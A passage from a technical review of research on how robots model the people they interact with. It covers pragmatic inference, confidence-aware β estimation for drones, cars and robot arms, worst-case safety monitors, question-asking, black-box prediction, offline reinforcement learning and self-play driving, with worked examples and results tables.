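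Suppose the robot uses ordinary IRL and starts with belief b that the person wants the wide shape. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place the last two blocks in either order and, if they ignore the robot, will put the third at the side half the time. A third block at the side therefore raises the robot's belief in the wide shape to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, and the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. For any b below 1/3, the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does.

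The remedy is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that people choose their actions with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants the tall shape would put the third block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, as the modelled person approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief in the right shape approaches 1 from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. They also prove that the resulting plan is optimal whenever each goal has its own signalling action and taking that action doesn't reduce the person's reward. Computing the plan takes no longer than planning with a known goal.

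This works only if the person is very reliable. The robot builds the wide shape only when the belief in it is above 0.5. With b at 0.2 and the paper's setting for the robot's own noise, a block at the side raises that belief to 0.31 if the person's β is 1, 0.53 if it is 3, and 0.95 if it is 10.

The pragmatic robot also relies on the person to be teaching. Suppose that 80 per cent of people want the tall shape and that everybody acts as if working alone. Half of those who want the tall shape put the third block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one, so it is wrong for 40 per cent of people. The ordinary IRL robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong only for the 20 per cent who want the wide one, but those people can never get it from that robot.

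In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that in any game with a shared reward, a pragmatic robot whose user isn't teaching does no better than an ordinary robot whose user is teaching, and it often does worse. The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that people who teach do at least as well with the ordinary robot as people who don't.

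They also tested both robots on recordings from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with safe and dangerous tiles, some of them knowing that another person would learn from their route. The ordinary robot inferred which tiles were safe more accurately than the pragmatic robot when people weren't teaching, and slightly more accurately when they were, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the ordinary model. Simulating that mixture reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which explains only part of the gap, so the teachers must have departed from the model in other ways.

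Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. They support this with mathematical and computational evidence but have not tested the robot with people. They also assume that both players know the list of goals and the robot's starting belief, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls unlikely in real applications of its own model. They leave out odd moves, such as placing a block far away from the others, because these are very unlikely under every goal on the list. They expect that a robot would typically lose confidence after such a move and not act. But a person whose goal is missing from the list may also make ordinary moves, and the robot would take those as clear signals for the wrong shape.

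## Noticing during operation that the model does not fit

A robot that only compares the hypotheses on its list can become certain of one that explains the person badly. To notice this, it has to check how well its best hypothesis predicts what the person does. The main method is to infer β, the rationality coefficient, together with the person's type, instead of having the designer fix it in advance. The robot treats a low β as a sign that no reward function on its list explains the person's behavior.

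### Inferring β together with the type

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents the method for a small drone that flies around a walking person. A low β usually means that the person chooses carelessly. Fisac and colleagues point out that a careful person looks just as careless to a robot that doesn't know their reasons, for example when a walker steps around spilt coffee that the robot can't see. They therefore call β the robot's "model confidence".

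The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of a type θ and a value of β. When the person takes action u in situation x, Bayes' rule changes this probability to

b′(θ, β) = P(u | x; θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(u | x; θ̂, β̂) b(θ̂, β̂),

where P is the noisily rational probability of the action and the sum runs over all the combinations. In the driving example, allowing β = 0 adds one hypothesis, a driver who brakes half the time whatever the robot does. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds on attentive, distracted and random.

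A driver who brakes at five of ten nudges fits neither type, since an attentive driver would brake about nine times and a distracted one about three. The robot that considers only these two types gives "distracted" a probability of 96 per cent, because a distracted driver is more likely than an attentive one to brake five times. The robot that also considers the third hypothesis, "random", gives it 76 per cent and "distracted" 23. Both robots wait, because their forecasts are below the merge threshold of 5/6.

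The third hypothesis changes the robot's decision for the driver who brakes for 70 per cent of nudges. After 14 brakings in 20 nudges, the two-type robot forecasts a 0.88 probability of braking and merges, which is worth −0.8 on average. The three-hypothesis robot forecasts 0.63 and waits.

| What the robot has seen | Forecast of braking, two types | Forecast with "random" added | True probability for a merge |
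|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 of 10 nudges | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Brakes at 14 of 20 nudges | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Assertive driver, eases off 3 times out of 3 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.20 |
| Assertive driver, eases off 4 times out of 4 | 0.876 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

The method fails with the assertive driver, who eases off for distant nudges like an attentive driver but rarely brakes for a merge. The attentive reward function predicts this easing off better than chance, so each time he does it, the third hypothesis, "random", becomes less probable. Adding that hypothesis therefore only delays the merge from the third time he eases off to the fourth. The robot learns little even from a failed merge. If he holds his place, the two-type robot tries again after he eases off once more, and the three-hypothesis robot tries again after he does so three more times.

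The delay also makes the robot miss some good merges with attentive drivers, who ease off three times in a row with probability 0.683 but four times in a row with probability 0.602.

A list of β values can also include high ones, for people who behave more regularly than the model expects. An attentive driver with β = 1 is very unlikely to brake fifty times in a row, but with β = 2 the probability is 0.40. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough for their drone.

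The update formula ignores the order of the observations. A driver who brakes five times, picks up a phone and then ignores five nudges gets the same 76 per cent probability of being "random" as one who alternates between braking and ignoring nudges. Fisac and colleagues account for such changes by moving the belief about β back towards even odds between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

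### What the robot can do with the warning

Once its confidence has fallen, the robot has several possible responses.

| Response | What the robot does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the forecast | Gives more probability to actions that its reward functions make unlikely | Detours and waiting |
| Plan for the worst case | Avoids any situation in which some physically possible action by the person would force a collision | Blocks many useful manoeuvres, such as merging |
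| Ignore the input | Keeps its earlier belief about what the person wants | The person's wish has no lasting effect |
| Ask | Stops, or names what it is unsure of | Takes the person's time and needs someone who can answer |

A car can't question a stranger in the next lane, and ignoring him would be dangerous, so it has to predict a wider range of behavior or plan for the worst case. A robot that works for someone can also ask that person, or not learn from an action its model can't explain.

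### Widening the forecast

Fisac and colleagues give a drone a model of a walker who wants to reach a known place by the shortest route. The penalty for each step is its length plus the distance that remains. Suppose she is 5 metres from her goal and can step 1 metre forwards, backwards, left or right. The penalty for a step to the left is 1.10 higher than for a step forwards. The model's probability that she steps left is 0.000017 when β = 10 and 0.25 when β = 0.05.

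A single step to the left therefore multiplies the odds of β = 0.05 against β = 10 by about 15,000, while a step forwards shifts them back by a factor of only 3.8. The drone's confidence drops at once and recovers over several steps. When confidence is high, the drone forecasts a narrow path to the goal, and when it is low, the forecast covers almost anywhere she could walk to.

The designer chooses an acceptable probability of collision, which was 1 per cent in this study, and the drone rejects any plan that exceeds it. A worst-case bound covers the drone's own flying errors, but the forecast of the person's movement is only probabilistic. Fisac and colleagues use the highest probability of collision at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. They concede that this can underestimate the risk, and rely on the drone to replan as the estimated risk rises.

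The experiment used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. A simulated drone crossed the same room while the recordings played, with β either inferred or fixed at 0.05 or 10.

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to a goal the drone knows | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Steps around a spill the drone doesn't know about | Greatest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
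| Walks to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The drone that always had low confidence in its model was no safer for being cautious. In the second setting it came closer to the walker than the drone that inferred β.

The evidence is limited because the people in the recordings could not react to the drone. The method also assumes that people won't react, which may suit a light drone that keeps out of their way but not a merging car. The simulated drone could move at only 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the walker moved at about 1 metre per second. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured test.

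*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) extends the method to two drones and two people. The model did not allow for the people walking around each other. When they did, the forecasts spread out and one drone waited for a person to pass.

Widening the forecast helps only if the robot does it soon enough. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues warn in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that people can always move in ways that a model gives too little probability, and that a plan may then only appear safe. Bajcsy calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a walker was not following its model. On a map of a bookstore, this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the walker was. Faster computers can't remove this delay, because the robot has to wait for the person to do something unlikely under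 the model. Lu and colleagues' fast predictor can only shorten the time between that action and the response.

### Planning for the worst case

A robot can also protect itself against everything the person is physically able to do. In backward reachability, engineers start from the situations in which the two have collided and work backwards to find every situation from which the person could force a collision, whatever the robot does. A safety monitor leaves the ordinary planner in control while the robot is outside this unsafe set, and takes over at its edge.

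Suppose the robot has merged ahead of a driver at the same speed. The driver can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and the robot at up to 2. Over four seconds, the driver could gain 24 metres on the robot if it held its speed, but only 8 if it accelerated as hard as it could. Backward reachability accounts for the robot's ability to speed up, so it requires a gap of 8 metres, while a method that considers only where the driver could be would require 24. A robot that could rule out any acceleration by the driver would not need this margin.

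The guarantee holds whatever the person wants, so no reward function can invalidate it, but it does depend on correct physical limits and accurate sensing of both vehicles. The robot also treats everyone as though they were trying to hit it, which leads back to the frozen robot problem. Bajcsy describes a robot that had to leave the room to avoid everywhere a walker could have gone. Her alternative uses the model of the person's goals only to rule out extremely unlikely actions. The model can then be quite wrong about which action is most probable without making the plan unsafe.

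*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the unsafe set according to how well a model of the driver fits. The model treats the driver as either a follower, who responds to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to respond. The robot infers this role together with β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It then drops driver paths with a forecast probability below 0.001 and guards against the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the rest. If neither role fits, the robot's belief shifts to the lowest β, so it keeps almost every path and the unsafe set grows back towards its full worst-case size.

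The simulations covered 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver at a roundabout and on a highway. One kind followed the model closely, another followed it with errors, and the third kept its controls constant, as a distracted driver might. The robot never collided with any of them, whether it used the full unsafe set or the adjusted one. The override rate in the table measures how often the safety monitor took over.

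| Driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full set | Highway, adjusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adjusted set also raised the robot's reward by 28 per cent at the roundabout and 24 per cent on the highway when drivers followed the model. As intended, it brought almost no benefit when drivers ignored the robot.

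Both β and the leader and follower roles matter. When Tian and colleagues removed β and kept only the roles, the robot collided in 25 per cent of its encounters with the distracted driver. When they kept β but assumed that drivers ignore the robot, it never collided, but the monitor took over about as often as with both. A model that assumes drivers ignore the robot cannot explain why a cooperative driver slows down, so the robot loses confidence in its model of the drivers who are making room for it.

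Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters from recorded traffic. The adjusted set was smaller than the full one, and human drivers entered it in fewer encounters. They still entered it in some, so it remains more cautious than people are.

The assertive driver would be a hard test for this monitor, and the simulations included no drivers like him. He eases off from a distance as a follower would, so the robot would become confident that he is a follower and shrink the unsafe set. When he then held his place during the merge, the robot's confidence would fall and the set would expand again, but the robot might already be inside it. A designer can prevent this by keeping the full set for manoeuvres that the robot can't abandon, but the robot would then merge less often.

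### A push that the robot had no feature for

Low confidence has a different use when the robot works for the person it is watching. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people pushing the arm. In one example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's reward model has no feature for that distance, but it has one for the cup's height above the table, and her push happens to lower the cup. With an ordinary learning rule, the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

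Inferring β and the feature weights together takes too long while someone is pushing, so Bobu and colleagues split the problem. The arm works out how the push u changed the features it knows, then finds the smallest push u\* that would have had the same effect on them. If the person used much more effort than that, they were probably trying to change something else. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

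where k is the number of separate components in a push. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. Someone who pushes almost straight down with 10 newtons, of which 9.9 act downwards, wastes very little, and the difference in the brackets is about 2. If they push mostly sideways and only 5 newtons act downwards, the difference is 75 and β̂ is about 38 times smaller.

The arm then compares β̂ with values from recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, to estimate the probability that the push concerned a known feature. It scales the usual change in its weights by roughly this probability, so a push that almost certainly concerned no known feature barely changes them.

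For the recordings, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once per run to change the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from their body. They calculated β̂ as if the arm had known different subsets of these features. The estimate was significantly higher when the arm knew the feature that the person meant to change (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change an unknown feature also noticeably changed the known ones, so an arm that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it.

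The main experiment also had 12 participants, aged 18 to 30, none of whom had used the arm before. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty path and the correct one, practised once, and then corrected the arm in two recorded rounds with each of two learning methods, one that used a fixed β and one that estimated it. When the arm lacked the feature, the researchers also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes.

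| Measure | Arm had the feature | Arm lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the arm's path and the correct one, in feature values | No significant difference between methods (p = 0.999) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β, but they noticed no difference in whether the arm completed the task or understood what they wanted. The p-value for unintended learning, 0.0046, doesn't match the reported degrees of freedom, which would give about 0.02. Either value is significant.

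In the experiment, estimating β stopped the arm from learning the wrong thing and did no detectable harm when the arm's features could account for the push. The arm still could not learn to hold the cup upright when it had no feature for the cup's angle. The participants were correcting faults that the researchers had chosen, so their pushes may have been clearer than those of someone at home.

### When a wrong feature explains the person well

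*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment and extends the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The arm learns after the demonstration, so it has time to update the joint belief. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the sets of weights had the same overall size, so the arm could not explain a puzzling demonstration with tiny weights and a high β.

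Twelve people used a robot arm to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table past a laptop. The arm had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The arm had no feature for distance from the person's body, and when people were asked to keep the cup away from themselves, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest β.

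The same request produced a failure from a different starting position. Some people's paths away from their body also kept well clear of the laptop, so the arm inferred with high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop. As with the assertive driver, a wrong hypothesis happened to fit. Other people's paths passed near the laptop and left the arm unsure. With all 12 demonstrations combined, its confidence was lower than in the well-explained case, but it still favoured laptop avoidance as the explanation.

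The arm's confidence could also drop when its model included the feature people were demonstrating. Its height feature added up the cup's distance to the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration lowered the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, which the model treated as noise. After a single demonstration, the arm was uncertain which weights were right, but the estimate from all 12 together favored the correct ones.

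Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong rule for how people choose. They say its biggest limitation arises when the hypothesis space is wrong but still explains the input fairly well, because the robot then treats the error as slight noise. Adding features can make this worse, since a larger set is more likely to contain an explanation for any single action. The robot then needs many varied observations, so that every wrong hypothesis fails to explain some of them. They also had to calibrate the method by hand for corrections, and the tasks involved only a few features.

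Their rule flags a poor fit when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. They suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could then stop and ask, while an assistive robot might dismiss the correction. Dismissing a nudge to a cup is reasonable, but dismissing an order to stop would repeat the failure of the car that kept driving along the motorway when its passenger felt ill. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys when its features fail to explain a person's orders. A designer can combine the two approaches by having the robot carry out the order now without changing its estimate of what the person generally wants.

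### Asking the person to repair the reward

A robot can ask about an input it can't explain instead of dismissing it. Two papers from the same laboratory test ways of asking, but both deal with a slightly easier problem than a missing feature. In both, the robot has the feature on its list, but the person's teaching gave it too little information about that feature.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) accounts for people's limited attention during demonstrations. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter to them or whether they were too busy to show that it does. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β. They estimate which features the person attended to from how much each one varies between demonstrations,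 since people who care about a distance tend to keep it steady. They judge whether the variation is large by comparing it with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursue the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task.

The robot then names the neglected feature using a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It relies more on the new demonstrations for that feature and more on the earlier ones for everything else.

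In simulation, the robot learned faster from such requests than from requests about randomly chosen features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm that either asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature. The researchers scored the change in the learned reward as a share of the full range of possible scores.

| How the robot asked | Average change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
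|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The improvement was statistically significant but small. Most of it came from the extra weight, which was justified only when the robot had told people what to concentrate on. Without that weight, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other demonstrations did. With the weight applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People who only watched the robot's behaviour often misjudged which feature it had got wrong, so naming the feature did direct their attention. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

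Asking a person for more demonstrations means asking them to repeat something they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two possible movements and ask which one the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is then all about the neglected features, so a standard method for choosing informative questions automatically selects questions about them. In simulation, this approach raised the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with using the earlier teaching unchanged.

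Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. Starting from the corrected belief improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to concentrate on. Each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, and people reported a lower workload. Merker and colleagues found that physical effort was much lower for these participants than for those who had given demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a scale of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

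The explanations can focus people's answers too narrowly on the feature they name. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward rose during the early questions and then declined, because answers about the named feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature the person had neglected, so the results don't include errors the robot might make in identifying that feature. In the simulations of *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot that wrongly doubted a well-taught feature began with a worse reward and needed several answers to recover.

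Neither method would have helped the woman who wanted the arm to stay away from her body, because the arm had no feature for that distance to ask about. Its designer could add candidate features beforehand, and Merker and colleagues note that language models can now propose them from a description of the task. If nobody has proposed the right one, a low β can indicate that the arm has misunderstood her, but the arm would then have to ask her an open question and turn her answer into a new feature.

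## Planning without a hand-specified reward model

A low β can indicate that a robot's reward functions don't explain someone's behaviour, but it doesn't supply a better prediction. Designers can also do without a reward function for the person by training a network to predict people's actions, training the robot's own behaviour on recorded or simulated people, or having the robot help someone without guessing what they want. Each method still assumes something about people and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

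### Predicting actions directly

A black-box model is usually a neural network that takes the scene as input and outputs the person's next actions. The simplest training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until its outputs match recorded actions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), researchers moved to learned models because rule-based ones reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the variety among individual drivers.

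For merging, the network also needs the robot's plan as an input, so the planner can compare the responses predicted for different plans. If the inputs include both cars' recent movements, the network doesn't need a list of driver types to learn that drivers who braked for a nudge behave differently from those who ignored it.

Suppose researchers record how assertive drivers respond to 100 distant nudges. A reward model fitted to these recordings predicts that the drivers will brake for a merge 88 per cent of the time, but they actually brake 20 per cent of the time. A black-box model could predict almost anything for a merge, because the recordings contain none. With 20 recorded merges, it would estimate about 20 per cent, give or take 9 percentage points. If the drivers are attentive, the reward model predicts their response to a merge correctly from the nudges alone, while the black-box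 model still needs the 20 merges.

### The 2019 comparison

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), compared the two approaches in a simulated merge. The robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a simulated driver in the middle or left lane. Two lorries block the middle and right lanes further on, so the robot has to move left. It earns the most reward by merging ahead of the driver, who then makes room. Waiting for the driver to pass is safe but slow.

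The simulated driver knew the robot's plan, looked five steps ahead and maximised a weighted sum of five features, such as closeness to the robot and forward progress. The reward-based model, which the researchers call a "theory of mind", made exactly these assumptions, so it only had to learn the weights, by IRL. The black-box model was a neural network with three layers of 128 units. Both models started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

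| Method | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | Drives beside a car at constant speed | Merged ahead from the start and improved with data |
| Black-box model | The same drives | Waited for the driver to pass and did not improve |
| Black-box model | Drives that the robot planned with the model itself | Waited and did not improve |
| Black-box model | Those drives, plus drives that followed the best plan for the true driver | Matched the reward-based model with about ten times as much data |
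| No model, only trial and error | Several orders of magnitude more drives | Never came close |

The black-box model failed in the third row because it did not initially predict that the robot could influence the driver. The robot therefore never tried to merge ahead, and never collected the data that would have shown that it could. The fourth row uses information that no real robot has, because computing the best plan required the driver's true reward function. Swamy and colleagues write that this version matched the reward-based model's performance, but that the robot still waited, on average, for the driver to pass.

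More data from the wrong situations doesn't necessarily help, because a planner takes the robot into scenes unlike the recorded ones. Swamy and colleagues cite a result showing that a model with error rate ε on its test data can have errors of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the planning horizon can quadruple the error.

The reward-based model's early success was also partly luck. Recordings of solo driving can't determine the collision weight, but it happened to settle above zero, which was enough for the robot to predict that the driver would make room. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if the weight had started at a different value and the later recordings had contained no influence, the reward-based model would have looked just like the black-box ones.

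### When the simulated drivers broke the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or swerved away if the robot angled slightly towards their lane. Others had weaker controls, disliked cars in their blind spot or judged distance differently in front and to the side. One panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. The last was aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot.

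The reward-based model did better at first with every driver. With enough data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the researchers again gave the black-box model drives that followed the best plan where possible. With the aggressive driver, more data did not improve the black-box robot at all.

The reward-based model did well there because two errors cancelled out. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged ahead. Merging was the wrong decision over the planner's short horizon, but it earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive because the robot made faster progress.

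In the driving example, suppose a short-sighted planner values a successful merge at 0.4 instead of 1 because it leaves out the later benefit. It then merges only if the driver's probability of yielding is above 0.926. Given the correct probability of 0.881 for an attentive driver, it waits and loses 0.28. A model that wrongly predicts 0.95 makes it merge, which is the better decision. Wrongly predicting 0.95 for an assertive driver would also make it merge, but it would lose 3.8.

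Swamy and colleagues also took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the eight altered drivers. The reward-based model generally transferred better than the black-box model. It kept predicting that a merge would work, which was a safer prediction when the driver was slower than the original. The black-box model predicted poorly because the altered drivers produced scenes that were not in its training data.

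The researchers acknowledge that they invented the drivers' deviations, tested one task and used one kind of reward-based model. In other tasks, a short planning horizon might make that model's errors worse, and they expect a black-box model to do better eventually if it has enough of the right data. They had dropped an earlier task, in which the robot approached a driver from behind to make him move over, because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. They designed the merge to make influence matter, which favours a model with influence built in.

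The study measured only the robot's reward, so it leaves open whether merging ahead of a driver determined to stay in front is acceptable. It had no human participants.

### Learning a summary of a person's strategy

A robot that interacts repeatedly with the same person can learn a short numerical summary of how that person is behaving. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) introduces RILI, an algorithm based on this idea. In one task, a person and a robot arm each build a tower from blocks, and the robot earns reward when its tower matches the person's.

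RILI assumes that the person follows one strategy throughout an interaction and then changes it according to some rule. For example, a collaborative person may copy the robot's last choice, a competitive one may avoid it, and a third may ignore the robot. The robot observes only its own states, actions and rewards. A network uses these to predict the person's next strategy and the rule behind it. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximize its reward over many interactions, and it learns to influence people because doing so increases that reward.

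Earlier algorithms of this kind assumed that everyone reacts to the robot in the same way. RILI allows several rules for how people react and lets a person switch between them. Parekh and Losey also prove a probabilistic lower bound on the robot's average reward with new people, provided they come from the same distribution as the people it has already met.

The researchers tested RILI in two user studies. In one, the robot learned from scratch to catch people in a virtual game of tag. In the other, they trained a robot arm on a pool of simulated people, and it then had 30 interactions to adapt to each real person. In both studies, RILI tended to earn more reward than the algorithms they compared it with.

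This method would suit the car that meets the assertive driver every morning. Its summary could capture his behaviour even though nobody had listed his type. But the car would have to learn from refused merges, where a wrong guess is far more serious than in a game of tag. It also couldn't learn about a stranger on the motorway this way, because the two would interact only once.

### Learning from recordings of people together

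Offline reinforcement learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation from a fixed set of recordings, which avoids experimenting on people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses a version that also lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings, to keep the robot from choosing actions whose rewards are overestimated.

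The algorithm was tested in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. It can combine pieces of different recordings. One player had put a plate down on a counter by mistake, and another had picked up a plate that happened to be close by. From such pieces the robot learned a strategy that no recorded player had used. It left a plate next to its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup.

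The researchers had 25 recordings of pairs of players, each 1,200 time steps long. They changed the rewards so that, for example, soup delivered by the human partner counted double, and tested the trained agents with ten people. Agents trained with the offline method earned more reward than agents that copied the recorded players, including those that copied only the ten best recordings.

In a second experiment, the robot also inferred a summary of its partner's strategy from recent play. It blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned to the more valuable tomatoes. This robot earned more than a version that received the same history but didn't learn a separate summary. All the methods earned about the same with a scripted partner who always fetched onions, which suggests the robot's advantage came from changing what people did.

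Hong and colleagues also report that reward was much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which they take as a sign of successful influence. This evidence is weaker, because a team earns nothing until it has cooked its first soup.

The robot here needs a reward function for the task but not for its partner. It assumes new partners respond as the recorded players did. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people towards a wrong objective can leave those people worse off, and want such agents to represent their own uncertainty.

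### Training with many simulated partners

A designer can train a robot with artificial partners instead of recording people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a varied population of agents with reinforcement learning and then trains a robot policy to cooperate with all of them. With new human partners, this policy did better than one trained with a model cloned from human play, and people preferred it. But in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, it did worse than offline reinforcement learning, because its training had not prepared it for partners who pursued the wrong strategy.

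The method relies on the simulated partners being varied enough to resemble real ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more kinds of partner often fails to prepare an agent for a new one. They instead train the agent in virtual versions of the task where some situations are off limits, which exposes it to many partners who play badly. This training improved the agent's cooperation with unfamiliar partners, including people.

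*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on the simulated partners and uses a small amount of human data to steer it towards realistic partners. The robot then trains with partners drawn from this model. The method improved on three ways of generating partners, including Fictitious Co-Play, even when it started from the same simulated population.

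### Self-play with randomised driver rewards

In self-play, one policy controls everybody in the simulation and learns by interacting with copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy this way without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

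Every simulated driver still had a reward function, with rewards for reaching a goal and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. But the researchers drew each driver's weights at random and hid them from the others. Some drivers were cautious, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. In the driving example, a designer would replace the collision weights of 4 and 1 with a range, say 0 to 6, and train the robot against drivers with weights from across that range. The designer would no longer have to find the right weight, but would still have to choose the features and a range that includes real drivers.

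The policy beat the best specialised systems on three independent benchmarks. In one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios based on real traffic, and the researchers judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In a long test in Gigaflow itself, it drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents. All the other vehicles in that test ran the same policy with weights that prioritised safety, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would drive among people. The researchers acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out the errors of real sensors.

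Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

Their cars also developed their own traffic customs. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a give-way line on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. Two copies of the policy can rely on such a custom, but a person on the main road will usually expect the other car to wait.

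The robot's own reward function was also flawed. The training penalty applied only to crossing the stop line, and about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations in one benchmark happened because the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

Randomising the weights produced different kinds of driver. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with about 19 per cent expected in random pairs.

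### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to prevent such non-human driving conventions without a long list of rewards. Each car earned +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first cloned a policy from a small set of human recordings. During self-play, they added a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the cloned policy's action probabilities and the new policy's, where λ sets how much weight the human example gets.

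They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenarios, in which the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
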